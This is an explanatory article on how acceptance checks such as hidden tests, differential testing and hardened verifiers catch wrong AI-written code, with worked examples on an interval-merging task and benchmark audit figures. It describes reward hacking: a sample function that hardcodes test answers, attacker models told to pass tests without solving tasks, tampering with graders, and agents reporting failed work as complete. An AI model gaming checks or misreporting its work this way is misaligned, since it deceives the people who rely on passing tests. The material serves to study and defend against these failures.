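# Hidden Tests, Mutation Testing, Property-Based Tests and Formal Specifications as Checks on AI-Written Code

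## What an acceptance check does and how wrong solutions get through

Large language models write programs from descriptions in ordinary language, and they write more code than people can review line by line. People who want to use that code therefore rely on an acceptance check, an automatic procedure that ends in a pass or a fail. The procedure is most often a set of tests, and researchers also call it a verifier. The idea is older than language models. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* defines acceptance criteria as the conditions that a component must satisfy before a user, customer or other authorised party accepts it.

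A check can reject a correct program (a false rejection) or accept one that doesn't do what the task asked (a wrong pass, or false positive). In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) regard false rejections as the smaller problem, because the model can try again. A wrong pass ends the search, and the faulty code goes to whoever asked for it. Four methods are meant to make wrong passes rarer: tests that the model never sees, mutation testing, property-based testing, and formal specifications with machine-checked proofs.

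### Write, check, retry

The solver is the model that writes the code, or an agent, which is a model that can also run commands and edit files. It reads a task description and writes a candidate program, and then the check runs on that program. If the candidate fails, the solver either starts over or uses the error messages to repair its last attempt. The first candidate that passes is the result, and nobody has to look at the others.

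*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for studying how agents cheat on programming problems, uses a typical setup. The agent works in a directory with four files: the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases, and a script that runs the solution on those cases. The agent can view, edit and run all four. The benchmark also holds back a random 30% of the original test cases, up to ten, and the agent is not told that these exist.

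A test case is an input together with the expected output, and a test suite is a collection of test cases. A person can work out the expected outputs by hand or record the outputs of a reference solution, a program that people already trust to be correct. For changes to an existing code base, the reference solution is often the fix that the project's own developers merged (the "gold patch").

A reference solution also helps to test the tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) builds training tasks from real GitHub fixes and requires every check to fail on the code before the fix and pass on the code after it. This removes plainly broken checks but, as the team notes, doesn't guarantee that the tests match the instruction the solver receives.

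Even a well-built test suite checks only how a program behaves on the inputs somebody chose. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, contrasts this black-box approach with proof checkers, which are more comprehensive. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) compares the set of all programs that pass the visible tests with the set of all programs that satisfy the specification. The first set is far larger, and a solver that stops at the first program to pass has no reason to check whether that program also satisfies the specification.

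### The running example

One small task is enough to show how this happens:

> Given a list of closed intervals with integer endpoints, merge all intervals that share a point, and return the result sorted by starting point.

"Closed" means the endpoints belong to the interval, so [1,3] and [3,5] share the point 3 and merge into [1,5]. A chain of intervals linked by shared points also merges into one, so [1,3], [3,5] and [5,8] become [1,8]. The intervals [1,2] and [3,4] share no point and stay separate, even though no integer lies between them. The input intervals may be in any order, and an empty list gives an empty list.

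CodePath's study guide for this stock exercise includes the case of touching intervals, where [1,4] and [4,5] must give [1,5]. By contrast, in *Disassembling Obfuscated Executables with LLM* (2024), each interval runs from the start address to the end address of a machine instruction or a block of code, and two intervals that meet at an endpoint do not overlap. The same function can be right for one purpose and wrong for the other. The task description has to state which rule applies, since without the word "closed" neither reading would be an error.

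Suppose the visible suite has three test cases: one with partially overlapping intervals, one with separate intervals in the wrong order, and one with an interval inside another. The first wrong solution is a table of memorised answers.

```python
def merge(intervals):
    answers = {
        "[[1, 3], [2, 6], [8, 10]]": [[1, 6], [8, 10]],
        "[[5, 7], [1, 2]]": [[1, 2], [5, 7]],
        "[[1, 10], [2, 3]]": [[1, 10]],
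    }
    return answers.get(str(intervals), intervals)
```

The function contains no merging code. It looks up its input in a table and returns the expected output. If the input isn't in the table, it returns the list unchanged.

The second wrong solution is a real attempt. It sorts the intervals by starting point and walks through them, extending the last merged interval whenever the next one begins before that interval ends.

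```python
def merge(intervals):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(intervals):
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The fault is one missing character in the comparison, which should be `<=` so that an interval beginning exactly where the last one ends also joins it. With that change, the function is correct and can serve as the reference solution.

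| Input | Expected output | Memorised table | Strict comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3], [2,6], [8,10] (visible test) | [1,6], [8,10] | correct | correct |
| [5,7], [1,2] (visible test) | [1,2], [5,7] | correct | correct |
| [1,10], [2,3] (visible test) | [1,10] | correct | correct |
| [1,4], [2,6] (no test) | [1,6] | wrong: [1,4], [2,6] | correct |
| [1,3], [3,5] (no test) | [1,5] | wrong: [1,3], [3,5] | wrong: [1,3], [3,5] |

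### Gaming and honest error

The memorised table is an example of gaming the check, which means passing by exploiting the check instead of solving the task. Researchers also call this reward hacking, because in training the model receives a reward for passing. The strict comparison is an honest error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) makes this distinction in its instructions to a language model that audits code. Branches that detect particular test inputs and return hardcoded answers count as a hack, but an ordinary implementation does not, "even if wrong or incomplete".

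An agent can memorise answers without access to the test file. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) lists two ways to hardcode an answer. The agent can open the file of test cases and copy the expected outputs into its code, or it can copy a worked example from the problem statement without opening any file. If the tests reuse examples from the task description, the agent therefore already has some of the expected outputs.

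Wrong programs that pass a check without gaming it have various kinds of faults. Stroebl and colleagues read ten programs that had passed a basic test suite but failed a larger one, and found faulty logic, neglected edge cases such as an empty list, and code too slow for large inputs. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers from a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the basic tests because they contained only whole numbers.

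An honest misreading is harder to catch when the solver also writes the tests. A solver that takes "overlap" to exclude touching endpoints will write a strict comparison, and may well add a test that expects [1,3] and [3,5] to stay separate. The code then passes the test, but both are wrong. Sion and April describe this as a failure that can happen without any pressure to game anything.

How a wrong solution passed the tests matters little to the person who accepts the code. Suppose the intervals are periods when a machine is in use, and somebody wants to count the separate periods. Both functions report two periods where there was one, and both pass the tests. The Qwen Team treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, in which the agent actively exploits a leak, whereas ordinary false positives arise passively from gaps in the tests. The team adds that any false positive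 in training rewards the wrong behaviour.

The distinction does affect the repair. Adding the test [1,3], [3,5] to the visible suite permanently rules out the strict comparison, but the memorised table can pass it with one more line. Monitoring how a solver obtained its pass can expose the table but not the strict comparison, which is an honest mistake about a boundary.

### The wrong-pass share

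The number that matters to someone on the receiving end is the wrong-pass share: of the outputs that pass, what fraction is wrong? It depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of the solver's outputs that are correct, a the chance that a correct output passes, and b the chance that a wrong output passes. Correct passes then make up pa of all outputs and wrong passes make up (1 − p)b, so the wrong-pass share W is

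W = (1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With the invented values p = 0.6, a = 1 and b = 0.25, 600 of 1,000 outputs are correct and all of them pass. Of the 400 wrong outputs, 100 pass. So 700 outputs pass in total, and 100 of those (14.3%) are wrong.

On a hard task with p = 0.05, the same solver produces only 50 correct outputs in 1,000, and the same check passes about 238 of the 950 wrong ones. W is then 82.6%, so more than four in five of the programs that pass are wrong, even though the check's error rates haven't changed. We therefore can't judge a check by its error rates alone, without some idea of how often the solver is right.

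Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the same formula from Bayes' rule and puts it in a form that is easier to remember. Passing a check multiplies the odds that an output is correct by a fixed ratio, a/b, which is 4 here. On the easier task, the odds rise from 1.5:1 to 6:1, so one pass in seven is wrong. On the hard task, they rise from 1:19 to about 4:19.

The odds form shows how much a check must improve. To lower W to 5% (odds of 19 to 1) with a = 1, b must fall from 25% to about 8% on the easier task. On the hard task, b must fall to about 0.28%, which means that fewer than three in every thousand wrong outputs pass the check.

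False rejections also raise W. If the check in the first example also rejected half of the correct outputs, a would be 0.5 and W would rise from 14.3% to 25%, with no change in how the check treats wrong outputs. When a equals b, the check has no effect and W is 1 − p. *EvalBuilder* (2026), a paper on whether language models can build benchmarks, reports such a case on this same exercise. The task asked for a function to merge closed intervals and came with a reference answer, but the scoring program never used that answer and gave all ten candidates the same score.

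Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that retrying a single task, with independent attempts, raises the chance that some program passes but does not change the share of passing programs that are correct. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) reach the same error rate for a loop that stops at the first pass. They also show that the average number of attempts in this loop is one divided by the chance that a single attempt passes. With the numbers above, that is 1.4 attempts on the easier task and 3.5 on the hard one.

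Across a mix of easy and hard tasks, though, the share of passing solutions that are wrong does rise with more attempts. Easy tasks mostly pass within one or two attempts, while hard tasks often need more. Later passes therefore come mainly from hard tasks, and most of those passes are wrong.

Suppose a batch holds 100 tasks of each kind. With one attempt per task, about 99 tasks end in an accepted program, and 34 of those programs (34%) are wrong. With up to ten attempts, 197 tasks end in an accepted program, so everyone involved would see the pass rate double, but 94 of those programs (48%) are wrong.

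Whether such a batch is worth having depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct result as 1, no result as 0, and a wrong program that passed as a loss, which they varied from 0 to 8. Accepting a program is worthwhile only if the loss is smaller than the odds that the program is correct. That means a loss below 6 on the easier task above and below about 0.21 on the hard one. In their experiment on short Python problems, which used Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models that newer ones have since surpassed, the best number of attempts at a loss of 4 was five or fewer, even ignoring the cost of computing time.

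The formula treats p, a and b as fixed, which is least safe for b. Because b is an average over the wrong programs that a particular solver writes, it depends on the solver as much as on the check. Honest errors occur without regard to the tests, so some affect a tested input and are caught. A solver that copies the expected outputs writes wrong programs that pass every time, which pushes b towards 1, and counting the tests in the suite would not reveal this.

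A strong solver can also make a weak check look good. Sion and April gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 precise specifications for three small services, five times each, and all fifteen programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests. With p that close to 1, W is close to zero regardless of b. Their result is reassuring about small, well-specified services, but the solver produced no faulty programs, so the result doesn't show how well the visible tests would have caught them.

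Hiding tests from the solver stops it from copying the expected outputs. Mutation testing measures how many deliberate faults make at least one test fail. Property-based testing checks a general rule on many generated inputs instead of a few chosen ones. A machine-checked proof against a formal specification covers every valid input.

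## Finding the wrong solutions a check accepts and adding tests against them

Anyone who already has an acceptance check can begin by looking for wrong programs that it accepts. Each one points to a behaviour that the tests leave out, and a new test can then rule it out. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect or generate candidate programs that pass the current check.
2. Run each one beside the reference solution on inputs that the check doesn't use.
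3. Where the results differ, decide whether the task requires what the reference does.
4. If it does, write a test for that behaviour.
5. Keep the test only if the reference passes it and the wrong candidate fails it.

### Collecting candidates and comparing them

The solver's own past outputs are the best candidates, if there are enough of them, because the wrong-pass share depends on which wrong programs this solver writes. Otherwise, a second model can act as an attacker. It receives the task and the tests and is told to pass the tests without solving the task. The attacker can find wrong programs that the check accepts, including ones that no solver has submitted so far.

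Software engineers call the second step differential testing. In the interval task, the solution with the strict comparison and the reference give different outputs only when one interval begins exactly where the previous merged one ends. Random endpoints between 1 and 1,000 may take a long time to produce such a case, while endpoints between 1 and 10 produce one quickly.

Real code bases need more work, because the right inputs differ from task to task. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) has a language model write a short script for each task that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The script labels each input by whether the issue (the bug report or feature request that serves as the task description) states that case. It first runs twice on the reference, and Rajan drops any input whose two results differ. It then runs once on each candidate.

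An audit should first compare the text of each candidate patch (a set of edits to existing code) with the reference fix, since the two may be identical. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, and did not show it the reference fix. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 were the reference fix. When a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is often the correct one. Without the comparison, an audit would have counted those 28 patches as evidence of weak tests.

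### Deciding whether a difference matters

A program can behave differently from the reference and still be correct. Suppose a third solution to the interval task returns the pair (1, 5) as a Python tuple where the reference returns a list. The task doesn't specify which type to return. Or suppose the fresh inputs include [5,2], and one program returns it unchanged while another swaps the endpoints. The task doesn't specify what to do here either, because [5,2] isn't a valid interval. But a program that leaves [1,3] and [3,5] separate is wrong, because the task requires merging intervals that share a point, and these share 3.

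*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as three nested sets of behaviour. The tests check the smallest set, the task requires a larger one, and the reference solution exhibits the largest, because its programmer also made choices that the task left open. A wrong solution passes when it fails only on behaviour that the task requires but the tests don't check. Simply comparing solutions with the reference finds these failures, but it also flags solutions that differ only in the choices the task left open. PatchDiff, an earlier tool for comparing patches with a reference, had this problem, and reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches as incorrect.

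Yao and colleagues therefore derive each test from the task description and use the reference only to confirm the expected result. A second model then reviews the test against the description alone and rejects it if it requires something the description doesn't.

The hardest solutions to judge are those that miss a requirement the description implies but doesn't state. For these, Yao and colleagues look at what several models did. If most models met the requirement without being told, the researchers conclude that a reader can infer it and count the solution as wrong. If most skipped it, the researchers blame the description and don't count the solution as wrong. They admit that this rule can excuse real errors, since models may share a misreading or skip work that no test rewards.

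In one case, a monitoring tool announces that a failed service has recovered after two successful checks. The reference solution resets its count of successes before making the announcement, so it reports 0 successes. All seven solutions that passed the official tests reported 2. Both numbers are reasonable, and the task description doesn't specify which to report. A test that required 0 would reject seven reasonable programs, whereas one more sentence in the description could specify the number. Ambiguities of this kind appeared in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose makers wrote every task from scratch.

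### Deciding which tests to keep

Suppose a model has proposed three new tests for the interval task, all aimed at the strict comparison.

| Input | Result the test expects | Reference | Strict comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,3], [3,5] | [1,5] | passes | fails | keep |
| [1,3], [2,5] | [1,5] | passes | passes | doesn't block this fault |
| [1,3], [4,5] | [1,5] | fails | fails | discard |

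The second test is correct but does not catch this fault, although it would catch the memorised table. The third comes from a misreading in which 3 and 4 count as touching. It rejects the strict comparison, but it would also reject every correct program, so the test has to run on the reference as well as on the wrong candidate.

If the reference solution misses a requirement, the rule discards any test that would have revealed the omission. The reference can also pass a test that rejects other correct solutions, such as the one that returns tuples.

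A solution can return the right answer and still have unwanted side effects. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, added unrequested changes to correct runs from two agent benchmarks. In one AppWorld task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who owe a share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. When Abrich repeated the last request, the tests still passed, because they matched each new request to a coworker but never counted the requests.

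Abrich then added a line requiring exactly one new request per coworker who owed money, and a similar count to the test for a music queue task. The changed tests rejected all six wrong runs and passed all six correct ones. They also passed 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had accepted. One of those 13 had started playing music without being asked, but both versions of the tests accepted it, since the added counts catch duplicates and not other side effects.

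### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

Rajan applied the procedure to 49 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of tasks from real Python projects, each screened for quality by people. All 49 come from two of the benchmark's twelve code bases. The attacker saw the issue, the tests a fix must pass, and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which it was told not to copy. It could propose three patches per task. A task counts as hackable if its tests accept at least one patch that behaves differently from the reference fix on some input.

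| Attacking model | Hackable tasks | Difference on an input the issue states |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (mean of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reference withheld (mean of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as much as on the tests. The right-hand column is safer to quote, since a patch that differs from the reference only on inputs the issue never mentions may be a legitimate alternative. The bottom row is closest to an ordinary solver's situation, because neither the attacker in that row nor an ordinary solver sees the reference.

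In the first version of the audit, from June 2026, the weaker attacker hacked 28.6% of the tasks. The November revision lowered this to 22.4%, because for three of the 14 tasks counted as hacked, the only passing patch was the reference fix itself. A person who read the weaker attacker's passing patches would have called 16.3% of the tasks hackable. Nobody read the stronger attacker's 179 differing patches. The stronger attacker's three runs cost $10.18 in API fees, and the comparison scripts another $4.18.

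Published scores are free to use, but they give only limited evidence of which tests are weak. Across 134 public submissions, models solved the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. The gap was almost as large (27.1 points) for tasks whose tests Sonnet 5.5 could pass at all, whether legitimately or by hacking. Most of the gap therefore reflects how easy the tests are to pass. Rajan found a modest remaining effect after pooling the three runs and comparing hackable tasks with equally passable ones.

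A task is hackable if a determined attacker got at least one wrong patch through. An ordinary solver may never write that patch, so none of these percentages is a wrong-pass share. Measuring that share requires programs from solvers that were trying to do the work.

Rajan found wrong patches that had passed their tests in the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers trained it on 5,016 agent runs, keeping only runs whose patches passed the task's tests. Rajan compared 873 of these patches with the reference fixes, leaving out patches whose text matched the reference. Of the 873, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 19.4% did so on an input that the issue described. A language model reviewed this last group and judged 60 patches (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes. It considered most of the others harmless, for instance because they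 returned the same items in another order.

The figure depends on that review. A second model, which didn't see the first model's verdicts, confirmed 56 of the 60 cases and added 32 more, so the estimate ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled any of these cases, and all the reviewers came from the same family of models. The same kind of audit gave 5.4% and 2.3% on two other public training sets. The last of these audits covered about 400 runs and cost $2.51.

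### Why new tests need a run on the reference

Rajan also had a model write tests against the patches it had found. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the reference solution, 65 (61.9%) failed. The failures came from ordinary mistakes in the tests: a wrong import path, a repeated argument, and an expected result opposite to the documented one. Adding these tests to the check would cause correct programs to fail.

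Running the tests is more reliable than asking another model whether they are good. In Rajan's experiments, a model acting as judge ruled 92 times that a test blocked the patch it targeted. Execution could settle 61 of those verdicts, and only 31 were right. Of the other 30 tests, 14 failed on the reference solution, and 16 passed on both the reference and the wrong patch, so they blocked nothing. In the run without any check against the reference, the judge reported seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

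The pipeline that runs the tests can fail too. One of Rajan's scripts applied whatever parts of a patch fit the code, dropped the rest, and ran the tests. Another part of the pipeline read the wrong file, so three repair runs wrote tests against patches that nobody had verified. Neither fault raised an error. Rajan now counts a test that errors or doesn't run as a failed test, and the pipeline stops if a patch doesn't apply completely.

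With these safeguards the procedure works fairly well. A second pass over the same training data brought the number of wrong fixes to 324, again as judged by models. For 290 of them, Rajan obtained a test that the reference passes and the wrong fix fails. For the other 34, none of the model's tests met both conditions.

The new tests also rejected programs other than the ones they were written for. On DeepSWE, Rajan found 12 incorrect patches from leading models that had passed, spread over eight tasks, and wrote a test for each. Of all 437 passing patches for those tasks, the new tests rejected the 12 and 19 others. Nobody has reviewed the 19, so some may be correct.

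Careful repair by people also leaves some wrong patches undetected. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version, once with the tests visible to the attacker and once with them hidden. A wrong patch passed the tests on 23 of those tasks.

### Adding tests before or after seeing the submissions

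The oldest way to strengthen a benchmark is to add many tests before anyone submits a solution. EvalPlus did this in 2023 for HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises, and raised MBPP from about 3 tests per task to about 105. UTBoost (2025) and SWE-ABS (2026) applied the same method to SWE-bench, and their added tests rejected agent patches that had previously passed. SWE-ABS looks for code that the existing tests never run, and adds tests that reject deliberately altered copies of the reference solution.

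Yao and colleagues argue that this comes too early, because the tests have to anticipate mistakes. Their audit starts from each passing submission. A model splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the existing tests cover. It then reads the submitted patch, looking for code the tests never run and for signs of gaming, and writes tests for possible faults. A submission counts as refuted if it fails a test that the reference passes and the second model approves on review.

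In this way they refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs (34.4%) by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks. The rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, which had only 28 passing runs. DeepSWE had a rate of 43.5% and accounted for four fifths of the refuted runs, so the overall figure mostly reflects that benchmark. DeepSWE's makers wrote its tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks.

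Some of the refuted programs are plainly broken. One task was to make a music server store the paths of album images in its database. The patch added the field to the program but never created the database column. The only test that counted towards the grade checked whether the server could find the image files in a folder, so the patch passed. The project's existing tests would have caught the fault, but the benchmark didn't run them.

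Yao and colleagues also ran SWE-ABS on three of the benchmarks. Its added tests rejected 8.5% of the passing runs and found only 9.9% of the runs that Yao and colleagues' audit had refuted. The comparison deserves some suspicion because they have a competing method and used their own verdicts as the standard. But when they restricted their method to tests written before seeing any submission, it did hardly better, finding 13.4%. This makes it more likely that what matters is when the tests are written.

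Yao and colleagues estimate that auditing all 2,931 passing runs on those three benchmarks cost roughly $26,000, or about $9 a run. A cheaper version audits a few submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It cost about $4,000 and caught 72.4% of the runs that the full audit had refuted, but the full audit had refuted only about half of the runs it rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute the extra rejections mainly to ambiguous task descriptions, because a test that enforces one reading of a task rejects every submission that followed the other.

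Their rate of 43.5% on DeepSWE is far higher than Rajan's for the same benchmark. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%, which Rajan calls a lower bound. The two audits used different models and slightly different versions of the benchmark. But before review, 542 of Rajan's 1,344 patches (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement that the task states. Two models independently reviewed these 542 and agreed that 47 were wrong, and a stricter review left 12.

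So both audits may be finding differences in about two fifths of the patches but disagreeing over how many of those differences are faults. No person has labelled either set, so the true wrong-pass share on DeepSWE could lie almost anywhere between the two figures. Any single figure for it depends on how the auditors decided which differences mattered.

### Training on weak and strong tests

Wrong passes in training reward wrong programs, so one would expect them to make the trained model worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tests this in a controlled experiment with a preregistered design and main criterion.

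Zhang trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 MBPP exercises for 400 steps. In one version, Zhang rewarded the model for passing the original tests, about 3 per task, and in the other for passing the EvalPlus tests, about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang ran each version with five different random seeds.

The model trained on the weak tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward. Zhang then gave both models exercises they hadn't trained on and scored them with the larger test suites. The model trained on the strong tests scored 0.20 points higher, and the upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. The weak tests inflated the training score but did not measurably harm the model.

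During training, 2,821 rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. Zhang reviewed all of them under written rules and confirmed 47.57% as wrong, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. In most of the rest, the added tests were at fault because they rejected correct code, used inputs the task doesn't allow, or required a convention not stated in the task. Zhang labels this part exploratory, and the confirmed share was initially 68.84%, before several revisions of the rules. Relying on the 105 tests alone would have overestimated the number of wrong programs by a factor of about two.

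The weak tests seem to have done so little damage because the model learned nothing new from them. Zhang found the same characteristic wrong answers in samples from the model before training, and their share of the rewarded programs didn't grow. A search for signs of gaming also found none. The experiment therefore covers honest errors, but not what happens when a stronger model learns to look for gaps in the tests.

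Zhang repeated the experiment with two more models, but they were just as small, and all the exercises were short. Zhang saw no growth in wrong passes after doubling those two models' training to 800 steps, although for one of them the test was too weak to rule out a moderate rise. The main experiment could also have missed a true difference of between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and recorded how many of the programs that passed the weak tests failed the strong ones. This predicted quite well which tasks would later reward wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). About half of such rewards came from 18 of the 250 tasks. Anyone with limited time for writing tests could start with the tasks that such a sample identifies.

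New tests should supplement the old ones, not replace them. Zhang's stronger reward used only the new tests, and 1.4% of the programs that earned it failed the original three tests.

### Hardening a check against an attacker

Adding tests does not help if the solver can tamper with the program that runs them. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first addressed this problem for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a command line and a program checks the result. They moved the grading into a separate environment and copied into it only the output files the agent was expected to produce.

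An attacking model that can read the check then tries to pass it without doing the task, and a second model repairs whatever gap the attacker used. Before a repair takes effect, a reviewer has to agree that it hasn't weakened the check or changed the task. Known legitimate solutions must still pass, and a solver that hasn't seen the check must still be able to complete the task. After each accepted repair, the attacker tries again on the new version.

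All the hardening was the work of a cheap model, GPT-5.6-Luna. Zeng and colleagues then let stronger models attack the result. These are the rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks:

| State of the check | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks | Successful attacks when the attacker can read the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
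| After the repair loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Against an attacker that can't read the check, separate grading alone accounted for more than two thirds of the improvement, and it didn't reduce honest passes. The attack rates come from a model told to cheat, so they resemble b, the chance that a wrong output passes, for the worst kind of solver. They aren't wrong-pass shares. Another model judged which attacks succeeded, and Zeng and colleagues chose the 102 tasks partly because honest solutions were available.

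The loop did better than a single round of repairs. When the fixer was given up to 15 successful attacks at once and made one repair, with the same safeguards, Opus 5 still succeeded in 24.5% of its attacks. Removing the safeguards lowered that to 18.6%, partly because the repaired checks also rejected more honest attempts, which passed 83.0% of the time instead of 93.8%.

Even after the full loop, an attacker that could read the check succeeded about five times as often as one that couldn't.

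## Keeping some tests hidden from the solver

A hidden test is one that the solver cannot read or run while it works. When the solver submits its program, the check runs the hidden tests and any visible ones, and accepts the program only if it passes them all. SWE-bench hides all of its tests, so the solver works from only the issue and the existing code.

Hiding tests works well against memorised answers, such as the table in the interval task. A hidden test is no better than a visible one at catching honest errors, such as the strict comparison. If the solver can see that a test failed, it can correct its program, whereas a failed hidden test only gives grounds for rejecting the program.

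### Three ways to build a hidden set

The easiest way to make a hidden test set is to hold back a random part of the existing tests, as *EvilGenie* does with 30% of them. Both parts come from the same pool, so a case that nobody wrote a test for, such as touching intervals, is missing from both.

A developer can also alter tests that the solver may have seen. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, in which an agent extends its own code over 5 to 15 steps. Some of the tasks follow a public standard with an official test suite, and an agent could hardcode that suite's expected outputs, so the benchmark also runs modified versions, such as tests for the Ethereum blockchain with different account balances. In the interval task, adding 7 to every endpoint of a visible test gives an input that isn't in the memorised table. But the altered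 test exercises the same behaviour as the original, so it misses the same unintentional errors.

Writing new tests that combine features takes more work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent visible tests that exercise one feature each and grades it on hidden tests that use several at once. If the task is to write a SQL database, the visible tests check separately that it can join tables, group rows and filter the groups, and the hidden tests include queries that do all three. Such tests find programs whose features work alone but not together.

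Suppose a solver writes another wrong program for the interval task. It sorts the intervals but compares each one with the interval just before it, instead of with the merged interval built so far. When a short interval follows a long one, the program can miss a later interval's overlap with the long one. It still passes all three visible tests.

| Origin of the hidden test | Input | Expected output | Memorised table | Strict comparison | Comparison with previous interval |
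|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the existing tests | [1,4], [2,6] | [1,6] | fails | passes | passes |
| Visible test with 7 added | [8,10], [9,13], [15,17] | [8,13], [15,17] | fails | passes | passes |
| Wrong order, nesting and touching combined | [4,6], [1,4], [2,3] | [1,6] | fails | fails | fails |

### What a hidden test may demand

A solver can't see hidden tests, so they should require only what the task description determines. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) calls a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes the tests and every other solution fails.

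A description can determine a behaviour without stating it explicitly. The interval task's description doesn't mention negative numbers, but it allows all integers, so a hidden test can fairly require [-3,-1] and [-1,2] to merge into [-3,2]. A hidden test should not settle a choice that the description leaves open, such as whether to return a list or a tuple. The solver could learn the developer's choice from a visible test, but a hidden one would reject some reasonable programs only because the solver guessed differently.

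*Multi-step SWE*, by Zeng and colleagues, takes each instruction and its tests from the same source where possible. For example, a step that asks for version 5.4 of the Lua programming language comes with the published specification, and the check uses Lua's official tests. The tests examine a program almost entirely from outside, through its command line, its network protocol or the files it writes, so its internal structure doesn't matter. Software engineers compared every instruction with its tests before a task entered the benchmark. The team acknowledges that some requirements may still be ambiguous.

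*SpecBench* follows the same rule. Its hidden tests add no requirements to those in the specification and the visible tests, and the specification warns the agent that people will use the features together. A reference solution passes both sets of tests, which shows that the hidden tests can be passed.

### How many faults escape

Suppose a fault shows on a fraction f of the cases from which the hidden tests come. One test misses it with probability 1 − f, so h independent tests all miss it with probability

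(1 − f)^h

If a fault shows on 5% of cases, 10 tests will miss it 59.9% of the time and 60 tests will miss it 4.6% of the time. As a rule of thumb, if a fault shows on a fraction f of cases, it takes about 3/f tests to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. That is 60 tests for this fault and 3,000 for one that shows on one case in a thousand.

The fraction f depends on how the developer chooses the cases. The developer might test random pairs of intervals, none of which starts and ends at the same number. If the endpoints lie between 1 and 10, the strict comparison gives a wrong answer on 11.9% of pairs, and 10 tests miss the bug 28.3% of the time. If they lie between 1 and 1,000, the comparison is wrong on only 0.13% of pairs, and 10 tests miss the bug 98.7% of the time. A single test of touching intervals always catches it.

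The number of tests for each behaviour therefore matters more than the total. In one *Multi-step SWE* run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that lays out web pages. It passed every public test but gave floats (elements that text flows around) the wrong size. Only 2 of the public tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. If, for illustration, an error showed on a fifth of float layouts, 2 tests would miss it 64% of the time, while 22 tests would miss it less than 1% of the time.

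An agent's own tests don't make up for missing tests, since they can be based on the same misreadings as its code. Across nine models, the agent reported its work as complete and named no problem in 52% of the steps where its work failed the hidden checks.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, but tests written by the same people for the same purpose often leave out the same thing. Zhao and colleagues describe a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. On the *SpecBench* tests for a C compiler, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a C compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so f was zero for this fault, and another 900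 tests of the same kind would not have found it.

### Retries and published tests

The escape formula describes a program that faces the hidden tests once. If the solver can try again after every rejection, it gets through much more often. Suppose each wrong solution to a task has a 2% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts passes is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 = 63.6%

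Iyengar proved that when a solver sometimes gets a task right, retrying does not change the share of passing programs that are correct. But if the solver cannot solve the task, every program that passes is wrong. With enough retries, a check that rejects 98% of wrong programs would accept one on almost two thirds of such tasks.

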